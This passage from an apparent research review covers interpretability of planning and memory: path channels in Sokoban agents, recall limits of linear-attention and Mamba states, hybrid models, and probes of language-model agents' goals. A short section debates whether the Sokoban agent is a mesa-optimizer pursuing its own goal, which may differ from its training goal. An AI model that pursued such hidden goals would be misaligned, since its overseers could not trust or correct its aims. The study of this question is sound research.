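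Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand and classed 59 as path channels, which hold parts of the plan. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Twenty of the 59 follow boxes, 10 follow the agent and 29 combine directions. Of the other 37 channels, some mark targets or the next action, and 21 had no meaning the researchers could identify.

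Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network uses both when two boxes have to cross the same square at different times. Suppose the first box must go right and the second must later go down. A short-term channel holds "right" for that square while a long-term channel stores "down" for later. Once the first box has passed, the "right" signal fades and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

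To test whether the agent needs the information these channels carry from step to step, the researchers erased it. They set a channel's previous value to zero and recomputed its activation from the previous observation alone. This removes anything that took several steps to build up but keeps the channel close to its usual values, which avoids much of the trouble with an all-zero memory.

Erasing the 59 path channels in this way cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The agent clearly depends on a plan that it carries from one step to the next. The other channels may still matter despite the smaller drop, because the board shows where the targets are at every step, so the network can restore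 a record of them at once.

The plan survives mainly because the network feeds its hidden state back through its weights and rewrites the plan on every pass, rather than holding it behind an almost closed gate, as an LSTM might hold a colour in a corridor. When the researchers fixed the forget gates at their average value at the start of each step, performance fell by only about 3%. Doing the same to the cell state lowered performance by 21%, and when they fixed the hidden state, the agent solved no levels.

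The researchers also edited the channels directly on 10,000 moves, trying to make the agent take a different action. For box movement, the success rate was 86.3%, not much above the 82.5% that probe-based edits had reached on the same kind of best-case measure. For agent movement, it rose from 20.7% to 53.2%, so much of the earlier weakness came from the probe. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had put weight on channels that only vary along with the plan, so edits based on them missed part of what the agent uses and disturbed other things. From the probe results alone, researchers could easily have concluded that the agent didn't use the agent-movement plan.

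Even 53.2% is probably too low, because the agent-movement channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included box pushes. Edits to the channels for the next action worked at least 98.9% of the time, but these channels come just before the network's output, so this result is weak evidence about whether the agent acts on longer plans.

### How the plan grows and shrinks

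Because single channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues could examine the weights between those channels to see how the network builds it. For example, a box might have a target several squares to its right, with clear floor in between.

1. The network first raises the "right" channels on a few squares near the box and near the target.
2. One set of weights then copies "right" to the next square along, and another copies it to the square before. The two stretches of path grow towards each other until they meet.
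3. Separate, weaker weights copy activity into a channel for a different direction, which lets the path turn a corner. As they are weaker, paths tend to run straight for as long as they can.
4. Walls, boxes and targets add negative values, which stop the path from running on through them.

The same weights can also undo a path. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value at the wall spreads back along it, square by square, and weakens it until another route can replace it. In one large level, the path from a target first grew upwards, turned right and hit a wall. The negative signal travelled back to the last junction, and the path then grew along the correct branch. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a path through it.

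They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was collapsing next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure is partly due to a second process in the short-term channels, where different directions at the same square suppress one another until only one remains active. On a level with two equally good routes, one normally vanished within a couple of steps. After the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

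This account also explained a known failure and suggested a repair. The agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the layers that hold its plan can run on a board of any size once a simpler readout replaces the network's output stage. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network could then solve some much larger levels but failed a simple zigzag level on boards larger than 15 by 15, no matter how long it ran. The later study showed that it failed because the plan's activity faded as the path got longer. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25, and a 40-by-40 version of the level with the wrong turning. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic.

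### Is this search?

Bush and colleagues say the agent plans through something that strongly resembles a bidirectional search, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets on several paths at once. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Their evidence for evaluation comes mostly from individual examples. In some, the agent drops a route it could not complete, or reassigns a box when two boxes have the same target. The probe's arrows moved to a new route when the researchers added a wall in the middle of a level, but sometimes stayed the same when they removed a wall and opened a shortcut.

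In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, with low confidence. They counted a process as search only if it generated several plans, evaluated the predicted outcome of each and selected the one with the highest value. They could not find a value for each plan in the network. The thinking time a level needed was also only weakly related to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

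A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues did call it bidirectional search, and argued that the strength of a path's activity serves as the missing value. They also presented the agent as proof that "mesa-optimizers" exist. Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own reasoning. The worry is that this goal may differ from the one it was trained on. Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three studies, so part of the disagreement is a change of mind as the evidence improved.

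One of their own experiments gives reason to doubt that "value" is the right word. The agent loses reward with each step, so a shorter path should be worth more. The researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The network seems to choose the path that connects first, or most strongly. Normally both paths start from nothing, so the shorter one tends to connect first and the agent behaves as if it were comparing lengths.

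The network meets part of the 2024 definition because it generates competing plans and selects among them, but it doesn't clearly predict how good each outcome would be. Bush and colleagues' looser definition fits better. Under either definition, the network has a changeable plan that runs from boxes to targets and drives its moves. That alone doesn't make it a mesa-optimizer. The researchers report only one mismatch with the training reward, the missing per-step penalty, which they describe as benign.

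### Other networks, another game

The main findings also hold for four other DRC networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from different random starting points. They labeled the channels with an automatic method and found short-term and long-term path channels in all four networks, along with similar weights for extending paths. The automatic labels were imperfect. On the first network, they agreed with the hand-made box and agent labels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

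Bush and colleagues found plans that probes could read in a DRC with one layer and nine passes per move, and in another with nine layers and one pass. In the nine-layer network, probes read box plans slightly better from layer 8 than from layer 6, but edits to the box routes worked far better in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers hold a copy of the plan and only one of them changes it. A researcher who edited the layer with the best probe score would have underestimated how much the agent relies on its plan.

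They also studied a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. Its plans improved from block to block within a single move. Edits to the first block steered it very well, although probes read the plan more accurately in later blocks. This network acts on a plan that it doesn't carry from one step to the next. A successful edit therefore shows that an agent uses a plan, but showing that the plan is stored in its memory requires a test such as erasing the path channels.

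All of these networks store information square by square, and the game is played on squares, so the researchers had a good idea of where to look. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the DRC agent decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses.

Bush and colleagues' preliminary results on a second game, Mini PacMan, show that what a probe finds depends heavily on the choice of label. Their DRC agent had to eat food in a 13-by-13 maze while avoiding ghosts, which it could eat for a short time after taking a power pill. Using the movement label from Sokoban, which covers the rest of the episode, they found little sign of a plan. After some experimenting, they had more success with a label that covered only the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a pill or an edible ghost, however far away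 it was, so a 16-step cut-off could only roughly match the agent's plan.

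## What do recurrent language models keep and what do they forget?

A recurrent language model has to fit text on any subject into a state of fixed size. No part of that state is reserved for a particular kind of fact, whereas the memory of the Sokoban networks follows the layout of the board. But the language model's update rule is simple, so researchers can calculate what happens to an item after it enters the state.

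### How stored items interfere

The basic form of linear attention adds one product to its state for every token:

S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_tᵀ

Here k_t is the key and v_t the value that the model computes from token t. The product k_t v_tᵀ is a grid in which every number of the key multiplies every number of the value. To read the state, the model computes a query q and obtains

S_tᵀ q = Σ (q · k_i) v_i

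so every stored value comes back, weighted by how much its key overlaps with the query.

Suppose the model stores two items. The first has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0), which stands for "red". The second has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 1), which stands for "blue". The state is then a grid with the rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). Querying with the first key returns (1, 0.6), which is red with a lot of blue mixed in. If the second key had been (0, 1), at right angles to the first, the same query would have returned exactly (1, 0). Sieberling and colleagues point out that when keys have d numbers, at most d of them can be perpendicular to one another. Beyond d items, some interference is unavoidable, and recall gets worse gradually.

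Many newer models use the delta rule, which first removes some of what the state already returns for the new key:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Here, I is the identity matrix and β_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model replaces. With β_t = 1, the two items give a state with the rows (0.64, 0.6) and (−0.48, 0.8). The rule preserves the newest item but distorts older ones. The second key now returns exactly (0, 1), but the first returns (0.64, 0.6), so red is barely ahead of blue.

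Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, compared how accurately one-layer models trained to copy random tokens reproduced early and late tokens. Three designs with the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. For plain linear attention the ratio was 0.88, meaning it copied the early tokens slightly more accurately.

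Mamba, the best-known state space model, controls its state with a selection gate Δ_t:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t-1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

The input x_t is the current token's representation in that layer, B_t determines where the layer writes it, and C_t determines what the layer reads out. A is negative, so exp(Δ_t A) lies between 0 and 1 and plays the same role as λ in the leaky memory described earlier. The gate Δ_t therefore controls both forgetting and writing. If A is −1, a gate of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old content and writes the new token weakly, while a gate of 3 keeps only 5% and writes the token 300 times as strongly. To preserve a fact, the model has to make the gate large when the fact arrives and keep it near zero afterwards.

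### Rewriting the text from the state

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole passages from Mamba's state. They ran each passage through a frozen model and used the final state as the starting state of a second copy, the decoder, which they trained to reproduce the passage. They trained a separate decoder for each passage length, from 4 to 256 tokens, and measured the overlap between the original and reproduced text with an F1 score out of 100.

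For the model with 130 million parameters, the score fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. We can learn little about the recurrent state from the score at 4 tokens, because the decoder also received a buffer of each layer's last four inputs. Larger models generally did better on long passages.

Some kinds of content were much harder to recover than others. The researchers measured the omission rate, the share of a word's occurrences missing from the rewritten text. In news articles cut to 256 tokens, numbers had the highest rate of any part of speech, at 50.8% for the 130M model and 22.7% for a 1.4B model. Among names, those of organisations were omitted most often, at 35.8% and 12.3%. With the smaller model, 256-token mathematical passages scored 41.6, compared with 69.7 for ordinary web text and 0.5 for strings of random numbers. Tweets in African American Vernacular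 English scored 59.7, compared with 65.3 for matching tweets in Standard American English.

Wrong numbers usually differed from the original in most of their characters. When a passage consisted of one repeated token, the decoder nearly always produced the right token, but it got the number of repetitions right only when the passage was four tokens long.

Hossain and colleagues link these losses to rarity. In a sample of text from Mamba's training data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. Determiners also had the lowest omission rates. The model lost more from passages it predicted poorly.

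The paper gives contradictory evidence about where in a passage the decoders make the most errors. According to its text, they omitted tokens from the start up to six times as often as tokens from the end. But according to the caption of the figure cited for this, later positions have more errors. Both could be true if the figure compares the decoded text with the original position by position, because one omitted token shifts every token after it.

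The researchers acknowledge that a failed reconstruction may be the decoder's fault, though they are somewhat reassured that their results match earlier findings on length and model size. A bigger problem is that the decoder is itself a language model. It can fill in "the" or a likely verb without finding it in the state, but it can't guess a phone number, so numbers would have a high omission rate even if the state lost every kind of word equally. Starting the decoder from another passage's state would show how much it guesses, but the study doesn't include this baseline. The results are therefore good evidence of what can be recovered from the state, but weaker evidence of what the state has lost.

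Lack of space is unlikely to explain the losses. A passage of 256 tokens takes about 4,100 bits at 16 bits per token, while the recurrent state of the 130M model consists of 589,824 numbers.

### How many facts fit?

Researchers measure capacity by having a model read a list of random key-value pairs and then give the right value for each key. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small linear-attention models on this task with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. A state of S numbers could hold about S/32 pairs. Changing the number of parameters while keeping S fixed made little difference.

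This storage is inefficient, as expected when keys overlap. A pair drawn from 4,096 keys and 4,096 values contains at most 24 bits, while 32 numbers of 16 bits each take up 512 bits. Even so, Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that one layer of the size used in their language models could hold about 3,600 pairs. They then trained single layers on lists of 4,096 pairs spread over 16,000 tokens. A layer with the delta rule recalled 3,442 pairs, and one with plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

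Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, derived a formula for a simplified one-layer Mamba. If the state has N entries for each of its channels, token vectors have D numbers, the vocabulary has V tokens and the text contains F facts, the chance of answering a single question correctly is about

Φ( √(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With N = 16, D = 64 and V = 1,024, this gives 97% for 16 facts, 81% for 32 and 44% for 64. The memory required grows in proportion to the number of facts but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary, so squaring the vocabulary costs as much as doubling the facts. Accuracy in trained models followed the formula closely. With several layers, it depended on the number of layers multiplied by N.

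The same study found a way to read the state without training a probe. Koren and colleagues describe the state as a hash table, a store that compresses keys and values into codes and finds a value by matching codes. Multiplying the state on both sides by matrices built from the model's weights shows what the model would answer for every possible key. In the simplified model, the result closely matched the true table of facts. Unlike a probe, this method has no trained part that could learn the task itself. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a full language model reading ordinary text.

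Larger states also help models recall information from real documents. When Sieberling and colleagues made the state of a 400M model eight times as large, its average score on six recall benchmarks rose from 26.2 to 33.1. A transformer of about the same size scored 41.6, so the larger state closed a little under half of the gap.

Part of the remaining gap may come from training. Lindqvist and Orvieto asked language models to continue a repeated passage, giving them the correct previous tokens at every step. For passages of 2,048 tokens, a transformer predicted 95.4% of the copied tokens correctly and a delta-rule model 56%. At 4,096 tokens, the delta-rule model did hardly better than when it had never seen the passage. After extra training on copying, it reached 99.8% at that length with a state of the same size, but its accuracy at predicting text it had not seen before fell from 49.4% to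 22.4%.

A likely reason is that ordinary text gives models little practice in recall. Only 1.7% of the tokens in the researchers' sample completed a rare word pair that had already appeared in the same text. Repeating some sentences in the training data and giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant context improved recall with a much smaller downside. One model trained this way throughout its training scored 48.9% at extracting facts from documents, close to the 52.1% scored by a transformer with standard training.

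A wrong answer is poor evidence that a model's state has lost a fact, because the wording of the prompt also affects how much the model seems to remember. In one test, researchers replaced the answer in a document with a different one and checked whether the model gave the replacement. One linear-attention model did so in 14.4% of cases when asked the original question, and in 60.3% when the prompt instead ended with the four words that came just before the answer in the document.

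### One phone number in a long list

In the capacity studies, the question comes after the list, so the model has to store everything. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) puts the question first. The prompt names a person, lists up to 500 entries such as "John Doe: 3948874628", and then asks for that person's number. The model needs to keep only ten digits, or about 33 bits, in a state with over a million numbers per layer. Mamba still does much worse than transformers on this version of the task, as Waleffe and colleagues had found in 2024.

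Yarden and colleagues compared this prompt with one that added the word "target" before the right entry. On long phonebooks, the marker more than doubled the accuracy of a Mamba-2 model with 8 billion parameters. A second Mamba-2 model, tuned for writing code, also improved. With the marker, accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew, but much less steeply.

To test whether the marker affected what the model stored, the researchers replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes on each layer's complete state after the target entry. With the marker, the probes identified the target's profession more accurately and in earlier layers. They conclude that the model's trouble without the marker comes from storing the target poorly rather than from reading the answer out.

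The probes alone don't establish this. In a state built from products of keys and values, a profession stored under a person's name can be read out only by multiplying the state by that name's key. A linear probe uses the same weights for every person, so a low score could mean that the state contains the profession but doesn't mark it as the one the model was asked for.

The researchers got stronger evidence by changing the gates. They copied the gate values at the target's ten digits, and at no other token, from the marked version of each prompt into the unmarked one. This raised accuracy almost to the marked level. Copying the values in the opposite direction reduced accuracy to the unmarked level. Multiplying the gate values at the ten digits by a large constant made the model nearly perfect, and multiplying them by a small one reduced its accuracy to near zero.

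So the gates can protect the number, but the model does not set them correctly by itself. Each layer computes its gate only from the current token's representation in that layer. At the bottom of the network, a digit's representation contains almost nothing except the digit and its neighbours. Earlier text influences it only through the states of successive layers, so the representation takes several layers to reflect that the digit belongs to the person named at the start.

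Yarden and colleagues traced this delay using probes to distinguish the last digit of the target entry from the last digits of other entries. With the marker, the probes could do this from the token's representation after one or two layers. Without it, they needed nearly ten layers to reach their best accuracy. In both versions, the gate values lagged several layers behind the representations.

The researchers then copied in the marked version's gate values for the first layer, then for the first two, and so on. Most of the gain came from early and middle layers, including some where the representation already showed that the entry was relevant but the gate values did not yet reflect this. Replacing the whole representation instead of the gate values gave a similar pattern. The main problem therefore seems to be the gates, rather than what the layers write or how they read it.

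This is consistent with the capacity studies. If the question comes last, the model has to store the whole list, and the size of its state limits how much it can recall. If the question comes first, the model should be able to ignore most of the list, but it identifies the right entry too late, so the wrong entries keep overwriting and interfering with the right one.

We don't yet know whether the fault lies in Mamba's design, which computes each gate from a single token, or in its training. Extra recall training has worked in linear-attention models, so training is plausibly part of the cause. Yarden and colleagues tested only Mamba-2 models on artificial lists.

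### The start, the end and the layers in between

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave two Mamba models lists of short statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked them to complete one, as in "Mike likes". The models did best on statements near the start and end of the list and worst on those in the middle. This gap was larger when every statement used the same verb.

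To explain why the first items were recalled well, the researchers looked for channels that hardly fade. They multiplied all the decay factors that each channel applied between the start of the text and the question. A channel counted as long-term memory if more than 70% of its entries would keep at least 70% of their initial content. Over 500 tokens, keeping 70% requires keeping about 99.93% at each step.

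In Falcon Mamba, which has 7 billion parameters, these channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most of these channels, the researchers set the channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. In the smaller 1.4-billion-parameter model, they had to disrupt more layers to get a strong effect.

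Adding random words between the list and the question weakened the advantage of recent items. Recall fell at every position, but especially for those items.

The good recall of early items may not contradict the reconstruction study's statement that early tokens are lost most often, because the two tests measure different things. A few slow channels might hold enough of the first statement to complete "Mike likes" but not enough to rewrite the opening of a passage. The models also differed in size.

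Researchers can estimate how long a memory lasts from its decay factors, without training a probe. *DASC* (2026), a study of how to compress recurrent states, ranks parts of the state in Qwen and Kimi models by how long each part retains content. It calculates the ranking from the models' decay structure, without running any text through them. The ranking suggests where old content could survive, but doesn't identify that content.

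In *ANCHOR*, William, Li and colleagues (2026) found that long-range recall was concentrated in different layers in another kind of model. They converted Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer transformer, so that attention in each layer covered only a window of recent tokens. For older tokens, each layer had a recurrent memory, a small network that updates its own weights as it reads. They removed the memory from one layer at a time and measured how much worse the model recalled facts from different distances. Removing it made a noticeable difference only in the first two and last four layers.

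Switching off the memory in those six layers raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 10.19 to 487.56. Switching it off in the other 26 gave a perplexity of 10.01. A model with a perplexity near 490 has largely stopped working as a language model, so the first figure doesn't measure forgetting. The recall benchmarks are more informative. A version with memory only in the six layers, some of which shared a state, averaged 41.6, compared with 43.2 for a version with memory in every layer. The original transformer scored 75.6 and the window alone 29.6, so even memory in every layer recovered less than a third of what the conversion had lost.

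William and colleagues also compared the states of different layers. The six important layers held closely related information, but each stored it along different directions, so the numbers looked unrelated. A probe trained on one layer would probably fail on another, even if both contained the same fact. This and the Falcon Mamba results suggest that researchers have to locate the important layers separately in each model.

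### Hybrid models: attention cache or recurrent state?

Many recent recurrent language models, including Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Granite-4.0-H, are hybrids that also contain some ordinary attention layers. These models have two internal memories, a recurrent state and a KV cache. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. Based on the sizes given in *Tandem* (2026), a study of running such models on phones, Qwen3.5-4B's KV cache becomes larger than its recurrent state after about 1,600 tokens and is about 60 times as large at 100,000 tokens.

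Researchers can cut a KV cache back to an earlier point, such as token 350, by deleting the later entries. They can't do this with the recurrent state, which has no separate entry for each token, as *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) notes. To examine the state at token 350, they have to save it at that point or run the text again.

Several studies have removed parts of hybrid models to find where they keep distant facts. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled the attention layers in three models, and retrieval fell to 0%. Retrieval was near-perfect when they kept just 15% of the attention heads, the separate units within those layers.

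*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) turns a transformer into a hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 state space heads. Removing any one of 11 attention heads badly damaged retrieval, but only 5 of the state space heads had the same effect when removed individually. This difference is partly a result of the design, which kept the 20 attention heads that mattered most for retrieval in the original transformer.

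Disabling attention can also damage a model's ability to understand the question. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) avoids this by leaving every layer in place. The researchers had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, erased either the KV cache or the recurrent state, and then asked a question.

| Kept from the context | Looking up a value or list item | Answering in the requested language |
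|---|---|---|
| KV cache only | 64–98% of normal accuracy | About 1% accuracy |
| Recurrent state only | 0% | 70–80% of normal accuracy |

The models used the cache to look up facts and the recurrent state to follow an instruction about language. The recurrent state also mattered more than the cache for maintaining a persona described in the context. With only the cache, a model told to answer in French could still name French as the requested language, but it answered ordinary questions in English. So finding that instruction in an agent's cache would not show that the agent will follow it.

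A reset can itself cause failures, so the researchers also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. This way, both memories came from normal reading. The two contexts had different dictionaries and different requested languages. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the cache's context, in the language requested in the recurrent state's context.

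The recurrent state did retain some information about individual words. After reading a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state often wrongly said that "sleep" had been on it. After reading "sunflower" and "moonlight", they often said the same of "sunlight". They rarely made this mistake with unrelated words. A probe that finds "sleep" in such a state may therefore be detecting the topic of the list rather than a record of the word. Afendulev and colleagues show which memory the model uses for each purpose, but they trained no probes and do not claim that the recurrent state contains no facts.

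Recurrent layers also help look up facts. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight pairs and a question such as "What is the value of mango?". In the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B, the answer first became available at one attention layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The researchers took the output of the three recurrent layers just before it, at the last token of one prompt, and copied it into a prompt that asked about a different word. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on how they wrote the dictionary. Copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect.

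Removing the output of those three layers reduced the attention layer's focus on the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy on the standard prompts stayed at 100% because later attention layers recovered the answer. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the three layers were irrelevant. Granite4.0-1B had no such backup, and removing the corresponding layers reduced its accuracy to zero.

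Zeng and colleagues conclude that the recurrent layers determine what to retrieve and the attention layers retrieve it. This is compatible with the results of Afendulev and colleagues, who erased the recurrent state before the question. The recurrent layers could still process the question and build the query from it, so they did not need to retain the dictionary. In both studies, the facts came from the KV cache. The recurrent state had to carry only the word being looked up, over the short distance from the question to the answer.

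This division of labour may explain why a larger recurrent state can help a hybrid find distant facts. Sieberling and colleagues trained a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer, then enlarged the KV cache and the recurrent state separately. On tests that hide a fact in a long text, doubling the KV cache raised the score from 51.5 to 53.0, while quadrupling the recurrent state raised it to 56.3. On the recall benchmarks, the model with the larger cache scored 45.3 and the one with the larger state scored 44.5, a difference within the variation between training runs. The larger state might hold some of the distant facts itself, or it might just help the model form better queries.

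Hybrids are worse than transformers at some kinds of lookup. *Retrievit* (2026) compared pure transformers, pure state space models, and hybrids of the two on artificial tasks. The hybrids needed the least data to learn to retrieve short token sequences, but transformers did better at retrieving by position than every model with state space layers, including the hybrids.

When a hybrid's recurrent state fails to supply exact facts, that is also weak evidence about what a recurrent memory could hold. Attention layers can do the lookup from early in training, so training puts little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn it. Single recurrent layers trained for recall held thousands of pairs. To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, researchers could continue training a hybrid while regularly erasing its KV cache before the question, then repeat the test with only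 the recurrent state.

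## What do language-model agents carry through a long task?

A transformer's KV cache still holds an instruction from step 1 at step 500, as long as nothing deletes its entries. But the model chooses its action from the latest token's activations, and attention adds information to those only from earlier entries that match the token's queries. Detecting what an agent carries through a task therefore means finding which earlier information reaches those activations when the agent acts.

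A model can retrieve the right content and still use it poorly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five language models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve everything relevant, their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew. The paper proposes having the model recite the evidence before solving the problem, which puts a copy close to where the model uses it.

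When the context gets too long or too expensive, the software that runs the agent drops old text or replaces it with a summary. The model continues from the shortened text, so it loses anything in the old text that the summary leaves out.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, provide a rough measure of how much old text matters. They ran agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 40 coding, office, security and web tasks. The agent scored 67.5 out of 100 with its whole history in context, and 56.4, 62.1 and 68.7 with a sliding window over recent history set to 5, 10 and 20. This comparison resembles the truncation test on the blind navigation agents, and suggests these tasks rarely depend on anything older than the largest window. The agent with the smallest window also used 56% more tokens, perhaps because it repeated work it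 could no longer see.

### Before and after written reasoning

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals and plans inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it navigated grid worlds. They gave the model each grid as text, with one token per square, and asked it for one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest.

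The experiment shows what the model carries forward within a step, but it doesn't test memory across steps, because every prompt showed the whole grid, including the goal. The researchers read activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model began its written reasoning, and at three tokens just after the reasoning ended.

The first probe took an activation and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time before reasoning, and 75.7% of the time on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time.

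These scores should be compared with the accuracy of a probe given only the coordinates, which the study doesn't report. In the example grids in the study's prompts, the outer ring is always wall. On an 11-by-11 grid, that ring makes up 40 of the 121 squares, and a probe could label all 40 correctly without any activations.

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the linear probe's low score that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the comparison is unfair. The linear probe adds a score for the activation to a score for the coordinates, so it can't represent even a ring of walls. Predicting the agent's row and column directly would be a better test. When the researchers used a simple target, the distance to the goal, the linear probe explained 42% of the variance before reasoning and the nonlinear probe explained 40%.

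The evidence is stronger for the positions of the agent and the goal, which matter most. The probe's best guesses for them were off by less than two squares on average, even on 15-by-15 grids. Always guessing the centre would be off by about 6.5 squares if positions were spread evenly over the 13-by-13 interior.

After the agent wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, and the next move became easier to decode. A second probe, a small transformer trained on 3,000 walks and tested on 300, predicted up to ten moves at once from the three activations.

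| Moves the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next one | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activations encode from the surroundings and longer plans towards the immediate action. The part about longer plans is doubtful, because random guessing is too weak a baseline. Paths often run straight, so a probe could beat random guessing by reading only the first move and assuming that the rest repeat it. If each move repeated the previous one 60% of the time, a probe that read the first move with 41.5% accuracy would get all five right in about 5% of cases this way. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also reported inconclusive results from nonlinear probes for long-range plans in models of an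 artificial grammar.

The probe's 66.5% accuracy is surprisingly low. The probe reads the tokens just before the answer, when the model already gives one move a probability close to 1. The probe may have had too little training data. It is also possible that the model doesn't store the move at those tokens, because it can retrieve it from the reasoning text in the cache when it writes its answer.

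Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model acts on the information the probes decode. On 7-by-7 grids, they replaced activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere, so that a different move was correct. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at all layers changed it, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the action. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model another grid, so one would expect the move to change. The study therefore gives no evidence that the model uses the map the probes decode at the end of the prompt.

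The agent's moves are also inconclusive. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one, and the researchers take this as a sign that the agent was following a blurred internal map. But when the goal lies diagonally across open floor, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a random move would be right half the time. Overall, the moves fitted the true grid better than the decoded one (86.9% against 82.5%).

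When the researchers placed a useless key on the grid, the agent picked it up in 17% of walks, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. A probe for the stated goal could therefore mislead, because even one that located the goal perfectly would have missed the agent's tendency to move towards the key.

The researchers also tried a version that does require memory, in which fog hides each square until the agent comes near. GPT-OSS-20B had its full history in context but still retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in late 2025, made the same mistakes. Both models' written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step. Squares stayed visible once revealed, so heading for a known dead end was not strictly a failure of memory. The researchers dropped this version without probing it.

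### Does the need to remember show before the agent acts?

Wang, Yao and colleagues studied longer tasks. They looked in the hidden state (here, the activations at the last token before the agent acts) for signs that the agent needs to compress its history or recall something that has left its context, rather than for a particular fact. They collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs on 600 questions and used a language model to label the points where either need arose.

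The researchers then ran a frozen Qwen3.5-9B on the context at each point and trained linear probes on its 4,096 final activations at the last token. They never split runs on the same question between the training and test sets. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the predictor used | Need to compress | Need to recall |
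|---|---|---|
| Context length and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| The same, plus the type of the last tool | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Word counts from recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Hidden state, linear probe | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Hidden state, nonlinear probe | 0.827 | 0.763 |

The hidden-state probe outperforms every control in both results, but the results have different weaknesses. For compression, length and turn count explain most of what the probe can predict. The probe's remaining lead of about 0.07 is not much larger than the variation between data splits (standard deviation 0.036 for the probe and 0.056 for the best control).

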